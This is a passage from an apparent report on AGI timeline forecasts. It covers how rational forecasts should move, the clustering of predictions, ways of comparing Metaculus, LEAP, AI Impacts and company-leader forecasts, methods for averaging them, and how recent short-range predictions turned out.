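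Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a similar case, in which a politician will win an election only if he or she makes no gaffe before polling day. Each quiet week raises the politician's chances a little, and a single gaffe would reduce them to zero. An observer who sees only quiet weeks will see the probability keep rising, even though every update was reasonable.

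The rule doesn't apply to median dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that current methods will produce AGI in 2030, and that otherwise it will arrive in 2070. Their median is 2030. If an experiment next year will settle which is true, their median has a 60% chance of staying at 2030 and a 40% chance of jumping to 2070. The average of those outcomes is 2046, so the forecaster can expect their median to increase by 16 years without contradicting themselves.

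The mean date does follow the rule, provided it is finite. In this example the mean is 2046 before the experiment, and the possible means afterwards also average 2046. Most AGI forecasts have a long late tail, which makes the mean later than the median. If such a forecast is right about the odds, its median should on average move later as evidence arrives, because a few very late outcomes would move it much later. This effect therefore can't explain why medians have moved earlier since 2020.

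### How much a forecast should move

Augenblick and Rabin also worked out how large the changes should be. They measure movement by the square of the change in probability, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the probability. Uncertainty is highest at 0.25, when p is 50%, and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For the forecaster waiting for the new model, it starts at 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.

| Release | Chance | New probability | Squared movement | New p(1 − p) | Fall in p(1 − p) |
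|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressive | 1/4 | 50% | 0.0400 | 0.2500 | −0.0400 |
| Disappointing | 3/4 | 23.3% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.0311 |
| Average | | 30% | 0.0133 | 0.1967 | 0.0133 |

The average squared movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. This holds for any consistent forecaster and any kind of news. If p is the old probability and q is the new one, a little algebra gives

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

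The left-hand side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. Since q equals p on average, the right-hand side is zero on average. An impressive release leaves this forecaster less certain, but a disappointing release is more likely and reduces uncertainty enough to make up for it.

Uncertainty falls to zero once a question is resolved, so the squared changes in a forecast should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For someone who starts at 30%, that is 0.21. Forecasters who keep making large changes without becoming more certain are probably overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew.

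Augenblick and Rabin tested this rule on forecasts by more than 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others. Prices for sports events on Betfair, a betting exchange, nearly followed the rule once the researchers removed the quickest fluctuations.

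We can put the Metaculus forecast into this form by drawing straight lines between its published dates. The community's interpolated chance of AGI by January 2032 was 50% in December 2024, 55% in February 2025, 42% in October 2025, 43% in June 2026 and 55% in autumn 2026. The squared changes add up to about 0.034, while p(1 − p) fell by less than 0.003. These changes largely reversed one another, so the community ended up hardly more certain than it began.

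That pattern would be suspicious if it continued long enough, but it is still much too short to be evidence against the crowd. For a single question that starts at 50%, the published method can reject consistency at the 5% level only when total movement exceeds 2.69. Augenblick and Rabin believe the true threshold is closer to 1.31, which is still almost forty times the movement Metaculus has recorded between these readings. The changing mix of users is also a problem because the rule describes one person's beliefs.

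Published dates alone cannot show whether a forecaster's revisions are reasonable. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values, however much they vary, some consistent set of beliefs would make the series likely. Unlike a probability, which must stay between 0% and 100%, a date has no fixed limits. An expected date that swings back and forth by twenty years might be reasonable for someone who thinks AGI could take a thousand years. Records would be easier to check if forecasters gave the probability of AGI arriving by the same few calendar years in every round.

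### A long run in one direction

Between 2018 and 2022, Kokotajlo's median moved earlier four times in a row, from 2070 to 2027. One natural reading is that he was reacting too slowly. A forecaster who expects the next revision to be earlier should make it at once, and a series of small revisions in the same direction suggests that the forecaster waited.

But a run from one forecaster on one question is weak evidence of this. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, four in a row would go the same way one time in eight. Dozens of people publish AGI dates, and those with the most striking runs attract the most attention. Moves in the two directions needn't be equally likely either. In the new-model example, the probability falls three times out of four, so three releases would produce three falls 42% of the time, even if the forecaster made no error.

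The news may also have repeatedly surprised forecasters in the same direction. Language models improved faster from 2020 to 2023 than most forecasters had expected, and someone who was surprised several times had good reason to revise several times. To distinguish slow updating from repeated surprise, a researcher would need the same person's forecasts on many questions, and would check whether the direction of one revision helped predict the direction of the next. Augenblick and Rabin note that their test isn't the best one for finding a steady drift of this kind.

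*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* considers the shift more convincing because forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which it calls independent approaches, all moved to earlier dates. The approaches use different methods, but the people behind them saw the same systems released in the same months and often read one another's forecasts. Their agreement is good evidence that something happened in AI that made informed people expect AGI sooner, but weaker evidence that they changed their forecasts by the right amount.

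A run of shifts in one direction does not show where the dates will go next. Years of medians moving earlier imply that the true date is earlier than the latest median only if forecasters are still updating too slowly. Between February and October 2025, the Metaculus median moved later by more than three years. Kokotajlo's dates also moved later in 2025, then earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project noted in its April 2026 update that it had told readers it would update in both directions.

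### Is AGI always the same distance away?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, using 95 public predictions made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date, and the pair counted the years from when the prediction was made to that date. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. They called the expert figure weak evidence that experts prefer that range.

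They also tested the competing joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Armstrong and Sotala apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

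Armstrong then redid the count with better categories and still found clustering, with 36% of all predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead. The clustering was much stronger among people working specifically on AGI (54%) than among other AI researchers (27%).

The joke is right only if the distance stays the same from one decade to the next. Even strong clustering wouldn't show that, because it could come from a single period in which many people made predictions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* looked for a constant distance in an edited version of the same dataset. It found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and its distance, and very similar distances for predictions made before and after 2000.

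The earliest evidence is mixed. All six predictions from before 1980 put AGI closer than the overall median of 30 years away, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But the median answer in Michie's 1972 survey was 50 years, longer than in most surveys since 2005. Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as made the six predictions, although his respondents seem to have had no answer options between 20 and 50 years.

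Armstrong and Sotala made the more worrying argument that the 15 predictions already proved wrong had much the same distances as all the others, so recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts pointed out a flaw: among recent predictions, only the short ones have had time to fail. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 people divided their predictions equally between 10, 20 and 30 years ahead. By the end of 2010, half of the failed predictions would be 10-year ones and only a sixth would be 30-year ones, even though people's habits had not changed. So if the failed predictions resemble the whole set, people's habits probably did change.

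A constant distance isn't always a sign of carelessness, either. A forecaster who thinks AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving every year can consistently say it is 20 years away. But this reasoning applies only if the forecaster has learned nothing else about AI in the meantime, which is hard to believe of anyone who followed the subject between 1990 and 2020.

More recent forecasts don't fit the joke. AI researchers' median forecast for HLMI was 45 years after the survey in 2016, 38 years after it in 2022 and 24 years after it in 2023. (Grace and colleagues give 37 for 2022 because of rounding.) If the median had stayed 45 years away, it would have been 2067 in the 2022 survey and 2068 in the 2023 survey, instead of 2060 and 2047.

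The median AGI date on Metaculus moved even faster, from 2041 in February 2023 to 2031 a year later, according to Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI. This shortened the time remaining until the median date from 18 years to seven.

### Narrower in years, or narrower in proportion

Measuring the spread of a forecast raises a similar problem. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the gap between the 10% date and the median for HLMI fell from 31 years to 20, which looks like a large gain in certainty about the first half of the curve.

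Measured from the date of each survey, though, the 10% date and the median were 7 and 38 years away in 2022, and 4 and 24 years away in 2023. The median was therefore about 5.4 times as far away as the 10% date in 2022 and 6 times as far in 2023. Relative to the time remaining, the uncertainty didn't shrink. The small rise in the ratio means little, because moving each date by half a year could reverse it.

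A drive shows why the ratio matters. A driver who expects to average between 30 and 60 miles an hour will expect to take one to two hours to cover 60 miles. With 30 miles left, they will expect to take half an hour to an hour. The range has halved, but they know no more about their speed. Similarly, researchers who come to believe that AI has less far to go will give a narrower range of dates, even if they are just as unsure how fast it will progress.

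The Metaculus forecast followed this pattern from 2024 to 2026. The last column of the table shows the time until the 75% date divided by the time until the 25% date.

| Reading | Years to the median | Gap, 25% to 75% | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 7.1 | 15.7 years | 7.1 |
| February 2025 | 5.1 | 11.5 years | 7.9 |
| Late October 2025 | 7.6 | 16.7 years | 6.6 |
| June 2026 | 6.6 | 12.2 years | 5.5 |
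| Autumn 2026 | about 4 | 8.5 years | about 6.6 |

The gap in years nearly halved over the period, mostly rising and falling with the number of years until the median date. The ratio varied between 5.5 and 8 without a clear trend. Most of the narrowing is what we would expect if users had moved all the dates closer by a similar proportion.

The gap in years between the early and late dates can shrink while the ratio of their distances from the forecast date grows. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the gap between Lifland's 10% and 90% dates for an Automated Coder fell from about 58 years to 43, but the ratio rose from about 40 to more than 50 because the 10% date was by then less than a year away. The ratio becomes unstable when the early date is that close, so it works better for distant milestones.

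When Lifland and colleagues published the August dates, they wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident" and credited better models and evidence. This kind of confidence is about how well a distribution is supported. It needn't make the distribution narrower, because better evidence can also give a forecaster good reasons to be unsure.

Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Someone deciding when a new law must be ready needs the gap in years, while the proportion is better for judging whether forecasters have learned how fast AI is progressing.

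### One person's doubt and a group's disagreement

When a group's distribution narrows, its members may have become more certain or come to agree more closely. The law of total variance, which Murphy and colleagues applied to LEAP's forecasts, separates these two effects by splitting the group's variance into the average of the members' own variances and the variance of their means.

Suppose one forecaster's mean date is 2040 and another's is 2060, and each has a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance of their combined forecast is 200, with 100 from their individual uncertainty and 100 from the difference between their means. That is a standard deviation of about 14 years. If both move to 2050 without becoming more certain, the combined variance falls to 100. If they keep their means but halve their standard deviations, it falls to 25 + 100 = 125.

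In LEAP's first three waves, the two parts each made up about half of the variation overall, but the split varied by topic. Forecasters' own uncertainty made up 53% of the variation in forecasts about self-driving taxis in 2030, but only 41% in forecasts of the share of drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs.

Experts' own uncertainty accounted for less of the spread when forecasts reached further ahead. For the share of US work hours that AI will assist, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast was 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 for 2030, while the part of the spread due to experts' own uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. Both this uncertainty and the disagreement between experts grew, but the disagreement grew faster. Experts who roughly agree about the present can still disagree about the rate of change, which moves their forecasts further apart for later years.

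These shares don't apply to AGI dates. LEAP hasn't published a split for its AGI question, and variance is a poor measure of spread for arrival dates. A few answers in the 23rd century can outweigh all the rest, and any probability on "never" makes the variance meaningless. The pooled curve may also be a poor forecast, since Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that pooling well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a poorly calibrated one.

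Using the probability of arrival by a fixed year avoids the problem of late dates. The total variance is then p(1 − p), where p here is the group's average probability. The eight Samotsvety forecasters of January 2023 gave probabilities between 44% and 75% for AGI by 2050, with an average of 62.5%. The forecasters' individual uncertainty made up about 95% of the total variance, and disagreement between them made up about 5%.

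If half the members of another group with the same average gave 2% and half gave 98%, disagreement would make up 92% of the variance. The researchers' forecasts for FAOL by 2100 lean towards that pattern, with one cluster near zero and another near certainty.

### Why a thinner band doesn't mean agreement

In the chart by Grace and colleagues, the 95% band around the average HLMI curve is thinner for 2023 than for 2022 because the sample was larger. A simple formula shows the size of the effect:

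half-width ≈ 1.96 × standard deviation of the answers / √(number of respondents).

Suppose respondents' probabilities for some year have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points in both rounds. The band would extend 2.5 points on either side of the average with 738 people, and 1.3 points with 2,778. It narrows by about half even though respondents disagree as much as before. The chart's actual widths differ because not everyone answered the HLMI question, but a larger sample narrows them in the same way.

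To find out whether researchers agreed more than before, one would compare their individual answers, for instance by checking whether the range of the middle half of their probabilities for AGI within a given number of years had narrowed.

### When uncertainty should fall, and when it may rise

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether a year of new data should make the group's forecast for an Automated Coder less uncertain. Lifland replied that uncertainty should fall on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily rise. He expected to become slightly more certain if progress looked fast or normal. If it looked slow, the remaining probability would spread over more years, partly because he expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly later on.

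The law of total variance supports the first half of this. A forecaster's variance before some news equals their average variance afterwards plus the variance of the means they might move to, so the average variance can't rise. Augenblick and Rabin's result applies the same law to a yes-or-no event. In the example of the new model, 0.21 = 0.1967 + 0.0133.

But the law applies to variance, whereas most AGI forecasters report the gap between two dates. That gap can grow on average even when a forecaster is perfectly consistent. Suppose there is a 95% chance that current methods will work and a 5% chance that they will fail. If they work, AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032. If they fail, it will arrive between 2040 and 2100. Within each period, every date is equally likely.

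| | Chance | Gap, 10% to 90% | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | – | 3.4 years | 92 |
| Methods work | 95% | 3.2 years | 1.3 |
| Methods fail | 5% | 48 years | 300 |
| Average after the news | – | 5.4 years | 16 |

Before the bad news, the 5% chance of failure lies beyond the 90% date, so the gap doesn't reflect it. The news makes failure likely enough to move the 90% date later, which widens the gap. A forecaster whose range suddenly widens may have been too confident earlier, or may have been right about the odds and the unlikely case happened.

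The Metaculus range widened when the median moved later in 2025 and narrowed when the median moved earlier in 2026, as one would expect from Lifland's answer.

### Four explanations for a narrower spread

If a group's range has narrowed by more than the passing of time and a closer median can explain, its members may have learned something. In that case, the same people should give narrower ranges than before, even when they answer alone, and they should be able to name the evidence. Their probabilities should usually have moved too, since Augenblick and Rabin's rule ties gains in certainty to such movement. People who cling to their first opinion, by contrast, tend to become very sure after moving very little. The best test is to check, on questions that resolve soon, whether the narrower ranges still contain the outcome as often as they should.

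Forecasters copying one another can produce a similar pattern. Convergence Analysis advises caution about the similarity of recent AGI forecasts because it may reflect information cascades. In a cascade, people follow others' stated opinions, so each new forecast adds little evidence. Copying mainly reduces disagreement between forecasters. Their medians move closer together soon after someone publishes a prominent forecast, but each person's own range may stay as wide as before.

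Organisers can test for copying by collecting everyone's forecasts before showing them anyone else's. The XPT did this, and disagreement among its superforecasters then fell by about 40%, but they had seen one another's arguments as well as their numbers. A cleaner experiment would show one randomly chosen group only the numbers and another only the arguments. If the first group converged just as much, the arguments probably contributed little to the convergence.

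A change in who answers a survey can narrow the range of forecasts without anyone changing their mind. If people who expect AGI after 2100 stop answering, the late end of the range moves earlier. Researchers can rule this out in a panel such as LEAP by comparing only the people who answered both rounds, but AI Impacts can't make that comparison for most of its respondents.

The question may also have changed. A condition that rules out wars, bans or deliberate slowdowns removes some of the reasons for a late arrival, so it moves the 90% date earlier by more than the 10% date. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, a 50% chance by 2035 and an 80% chance by 2060, and assigns the other 20% to a permanent ban. This forecaster has no 90% date. If they are told to assume no ban, they divide each probability by 0.8. The chance of arrival by 2028 rises to 12.5% and the chance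 by 2060 rises to 100%, so the 90% date now falls before 2060.

The AI Futures Project adopted a condition of this kind in August 2026, when it assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption may explain part of the large move in Lifland's 90% date for an Automated Coder. Asking each forecaster for dates with and without the assumption in the same round would show how much of the move it explains.

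## Comparing forecasts from different groups

In early December 2026, the median AGI date on Metaculus was April 2030, while the latest published median from LEAP's experts was 2050. The two groups probably disagree, but they answered different questions seven months apart, and only the experts' date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

### Putting two forecasts on one scale

To compare two groups fairly, one has to match four things:

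1. The milestone. If the definitions differ, people who answered both can supply a rough conversion.
2. The date of asking. Readings from the same few weeks are best. Ruling out the years that have since passed without AGI brings an old forecast up to date on time, but not on news.
3. The assumptions. HLMI dates assume no disruption to science, the AI Futures Project's dates assume the fastest feasible progress, and LEAP's assume agreement before 2100. Metaculus users assume none of these.
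4. The percentile, and the method that produced it.

Whatever gap remains is a difference between the people.

Removing an assumption requires the group's own estimate of how likely it is to hold:

P(by year t) = P(holds) × P(by t, if it holds) + P(fails) × P(by t, if it fails).

LEAP published enough data to do this, because its experts gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and the last term is zero for any earlier year. AI Impacts didn't ask researchers how likely a disruption is. If they had given a 10% chance to a disruption that ruled out HLMI before 2047, their 50% forecast for that year would fall to 45%, and their median would move several years later.

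In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. These percentages are shares of forecasters, but they can be mistaken for the probability that HLMI will arrive by those dates. Someone who expects HLMI by 2040 might give it a 60% or a 95% chance of arriving by then.

### LEAP experts and Metaculus users in 2026

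LEAP's experts answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The nearest Metaculus reading with all three dates is from June, when the median was February 2033. Using the June reading instead of December's cuts the gap from 20 years to 17.

The experts' median of 2050 in LEAP assumes that the panel agrees before 2100. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the median to 2057 or 2058, which widens the gap with the Metaculus median again, to about 24 years. The same calculation gives the other two percentiles.

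| Percentile | LEAP experts, without the assumption | Metaculus users, June 2026 | Gap | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 2042 | March 2029 | About 13 years | 5.6 |
| 50% | About 2057 | February 2033 | About 24 years | 4.7 |
| 75% | About 2091 | June 2041 | About 50 years | 4.3 |

The 75% date for LEAP is very rough, because the published dates stop at 2065 and the calculation spreads the remaining probability evenly up to 2100. The groups seem to disagree most, in years, about the late dates. But the experts' dates are four to six times as far away at every percentile, so the main disagreement may be about the speed of progress.

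The milestones are harder to match. An AI could do every desk job, as LEAP requires, and still fail to assemble the model car in the Metaculus question. Another could pass all four Metaculus tests but be unable to run a months-long project. So we can't tell from the definitions alone which milestone comes first, and neither group has published forecasts for both.

Two other surveys suggest how much later forecasts might be under a harder definition. Superforecasters in the XPT expected a system to pass four tests in 2060 and Nick Bostrom to agree in about 2077 that AGI exists, which is about 1.5 times as far away. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and a 50% chance that within 50 years it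 could automate 99% of them.

If LEAP's milestone is 1.5 to 2 times as far away as the Metaculus one, Metaculus users would expect it between 2036 and 2040, and the gap between the two groups' forecasts would be about 18 to 21 years. But if the model car requirement is what delays the Metaculus date, dropping it would make that date earlier and the gap wider.

The last step, matching how each group's forecasts are combined, isn't possible with the published figures. LEAP's dates are medians of separate answers, while Metaculus merges whole distributions and gives more weight to recent ones. Applying Metaculus's method to LEAP would require each panelist's answers. The choice of method probably affects the 25% and 75% dates more than the median.

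These corrections can't easily explain a gap of roughly two decades, so much of it probably comes from who answered. The Metaculus users' apparent interest in AI is a more likely reason than general forecasting skill, because LEAP's superforecasters gave a median only three years earlier than the experts did. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, even people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates.

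Forecasts of a nearer milestone could help show where the groups disagree. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. If Metaculus users gave similar dates, the groups would have to disagree about how long it takes to get from that milestone to AGI. Asking a random half of LEAP's participants the Metaculus question would be an even better test.

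### The groups side by side

The table gives the published dates without these corrections. The 25% dates for researchers' HLMI forecasts, the XPT, Samotsvety and company leaders come from 80,000 Hours.

| Group | Milestone | Asked | 25% date | 50% date | Assumptions and selection effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | HLMI | October 2023 | About 2032 | 2047 | Assumes no disruption; 15% response rate |
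| AI researchers | FAOL | October 2023 | After 2051 | 2116 | Same survey, different respondents |
| LEAP experts | AGI, as judged by the panel | April–May 2026 | 2039 | 2050 | Assumes agreement before 2100; 7% of the recruitment list took part |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI, as judged by the panel | April–May 2026 | – | 2047 | Assumes agreement before 2100; chosen for records on short-range questions |
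| Metaculus users | Four tests, with robotics | June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | Volunteers, probably keen on AI; recent forecasts dominate |
| Metaculus users | Four tests, with robotics | Autumn 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | As above |
| XPT superforecasters | Four tests, no robotics | October 2022 | 2047 or 2048 | 2060 | Chosen for records on short-range questions; answered before ChatGPT |
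| Samotsvety | Hard Turing test | January 2023 | About 2029 | 2041 | Eight volunteers with a strong interest in AI |
| AI Futures Project authors | TED-AI | November 2026 | Before 2028 | Around the start of 2028 | Assumes no deliberate slowdown; a small team known for early dates |
| AI company leaders | Unclear | January 2025 | 2026 | – | Believers in AGI with a financial interest in it |

The forecasts from 2022 and 2023 are too old to show what those groups think now.

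### Company leaders

The leaders of AI companies rarely say how likely a date is. In January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, they predicted AGI in two to five years, or between early 2027 and early 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written in early 2026, reports that some credible forecasters, including leaders of top laboratories, expected it in one to four years. That is almost the same period, so the expected wait fell by about a year because time had passed, not because the predicted dates had moved earlier. Neither source gives a percentile, and the two may not describe the same people.

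In February 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI would be like a new country of highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". TheKEY earlier date is the earliest he considered plausible, and the later one is something like his 90th or 95th percentile. He gave no median or most likely year, so a headline of "AGI by 2027" would report only the early end of his forecast.

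Amodei's forecast for a country of geniuses is consistent with the estimate he gave in a 2023 interview. He gave a similar number of years then, but for a much easier milestone, an AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Critics suspect from the similarity that his date stays two or three years ahead.

80,000 Hours considers AI company leaders the group that has been most right about recent progress, although too optimistic. They see their companies' next models before anyone outside does. This should help them most with forecasts for the next year or two, because an unreleased model is good evidence about 2027 but much weaker evidence about whether AGI could take until 2045. Their early dates therefore deserve more attention than their confidence that AGI won't take long.

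Leaders of AI companies also gain from sounding optimistic, since early dates attract investors and staff. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist* as saying that companies make such claims partly for marketing. Even leaders who are sincere may be unrepresentative, because people who thought AGI was a century away were unlikely to start a company to build it.

Spending is harder to fake than a statement, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats investment as an informed bet by people with something to lose. But a data centre can be profitable without AGI, so the investment shows that companies expect useful AI and is only weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Anonymous forecasts from company leaders, with percentiles and a fixed definition, would be more informative. The closest published evidence is from LEAP's industry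 experts, most of whom didn't work for leading AI companies. Their forecasts were much the same as those of LEAP's other experts.

### Differences within one survey

People who answer the same survey at the same time can give forecasts that are decades apart. In the best-documented example, AI researchers' forecasts differed according to where they took their first degree.

| Survey | Researchers educated in Asia | Compared with |
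|---|---|---|
| 2016 | HLMI 30 years away | 74 years for those educated in North America |
| 2019 | Dates 49% closer | Those educated in North America |
| 2022 | Significantly earlier, no figure published | Those educated in North America |
| 2023 | 11 years earlier | Everyone else combined |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which also gives medians of 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. The 2019 figure comes from a separate survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Grace and colleagues report the later two.

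The 44-year gap in 2016 isn't directly comparable with the 11-year gap in 2023, because the 2023 comparison group includes Europe and other regions and because all the dates had moved closer. Grace and colleagues found that researchers educated in Asia still gave significantly earlier dates in 2023 than those educated in North America, but they don't give the size of that gap. If we treat the overall 24-year wait in 2023 as an average, researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI in about 17 years and everyone else in about 28, which makes the Asia group's wait about 40% shorter, compared with 59% in 2016.

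Nobody has established the cause. The place of a first degree is only a proxy for where someone comes from, and many of the researchers educated in Asia now work elsewhere. The share of respondents educated in Asia does affect comparisons between groups, but not enough to explain the largest gaps. On the same rough figures, raising that share from 39% to 60% would shorten the average wait by only about two years.

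Forecasts also differ between groups within the same survey. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at the two general AI conferences. In the 2019 survey, the main sample gave a median of 2060. People who had also answered in 2016 saw the older wording again and gave a median of 2076. Their forecast was 14 years later than in 2016.

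Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how much they thought their view of when HLMI would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% answered "a lot", and 44% answered "not much".

### Todd's review and the 25% date

Benjamin Todd's review for 80,000 Hours compares company leaders, AI researchers, Metaculus users, the XPT superforecasters and Samotsvety by the date by which each gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving. This date has advantages over the median, because a 25% chance is high enough to justify preparing and the date depends less on how much probability a group puts on AGI arriving in the 22nd century or never.

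Comparing only an early percentile can also hide disagreement between groups. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same question at about the same time. The groups' median 10% dates ranged from 2020 to 2024, their 50% dates from 2040 to 2050, and their 90% dates from 2065 to 2093.

Most of the groups in Todd's table were never asked for a 25% date. AI Impacts asks for other percentiles or fixed years, and Samotsvety's date is inferred from its forecast for 2030. The leaders' date is the weakest, because Todd lists them as giving AGI a 25% chance by 2026, but they had predicted it in two to five years, which meant 2027 at the earliest.

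Whether researchers' forecasts are earlier or later than superforecasters' depends on the milestone. Todd uses HLMI, for which the researchers' 25% date is about 2032, well before the XPT superforecasters' 2047. The researchers' FAOL curve reaches only 20% in 2051, according to Adamczewski (Todd writes 2079), so on that milestone they would be the later group. Todd also notes that the median researcher gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, which is hard to reconcile with a 25% chance that it could do every task by 2032.

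The table is also older than the text around it. It gives the Metaculus 25% date as 2027, from January 2025, while the text gives 2029, from February 2026. These problems don't undermine Todd's modest conclusion that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many experts think it will take much longer.

### Averaging, weighting and reporting the range

Todd reaches that conclusion by giving some weight to every group's forecasts. Averaging requires no judgement about which group forecasts best, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Grace and colleagues point out that in other fields the average of many poor predictions can be fairly accurate.

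Averaging probabilities is better than averaging dates. LEAP's experts give AGI about a 25% chance of arriving by late 2041, and Metaculus users gave it about 75% in June 2026. The average of these probabilities is about 50%, which puts the combined median in late 2041, whereas averaging the two groups' medians gives 2045. Either method produces a date that is neither group's median and combines forecasts of two different milestones.

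Averaging works much less well if the groups make the same mistakes. If n forecasts are equally good, each has an error variance of σ², and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Averaging forecasts from five independent groups reduces the typical error to 45% of a single group's. If the groups' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the typical error falls only to 82%, and adding a hundred more groups would barely reduce it further. Nobody knows the real correlation for AGI dates, but it is probably high, because the groups follow the same news and one another's forecasts. Some people also belong to more than one group. Lifland has forecast with both Samotsvety and the AI Futures Project, so treating the two groups' forecasts as separate evidence counts some of the same opinions twice.

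Weighting the groups by their track records would make sense if some are reliably better than others, but the result depends heavily on the weights chosen. For example, giving Metaculus three times the weight of LEAP's experts would move the combined median from late 2041 to about 2037. LEAP may eventually supply better weights. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute plans to identify its most accurate forecasters.

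But all the available track records cover short-range questions. After a few years of surprisingly fast progress, someone who always expects fast progress would get a large weight, even if a slowdown was about to start. Giving more weight to senior researchers instead would probably change little, because neither citations nor time in the field made a significant difference to researchers' HLMI dates in 2023.

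The remaining option is to report the range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that governments plan for several possible futures instead of one date, as they do for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. It suggests setting triggers for revising the plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Todd argues similarly, by analogy, that if 30% of experts say an aeroplane will explode and 70% say it won't, nobody should board it as if it were safe.

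The aeroplane argument works because people lose little by staying on the ground. Preparing for AGI in 2028 can be expensive, and a range doesn't show how much to spend on preparing for that date rather than for 2050. Each end of the range also depends on a single group, the one with the earliest or latest forecast, however old or careless that forecast is. A range of medians is also narrower than the range of plausible arrival dates, because each group gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive after its median.

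Reporting each group's probabilities for a few fixed years would avoid the last problem. For late 2041, a report could list LEAP's 25% and Metaculus's 75% side by side, with the definition each group used and the date of each forecast. A planner who needs a single number could then take a simple or weighted average, and anyone who disagreed with the weights could change them.

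## How the forecasters' shorter-range predictions turned out

Nobody can check a forecast AGI date until AGI arrives or the date passes. But the same forecasters also predict test scores and company revenues a year or two ahead, and many of those predictions can now be checked.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself. Several of his own forecasts came from LEAP, which he joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming benchmark.

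| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (AI 2027) | About $65 billion |
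| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

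Todd says he underestimated progress because of two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between what the old and new rates implied. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% over some period, steady progress would later take it from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, not from 10% to 12%.

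### How long a task AI can complete

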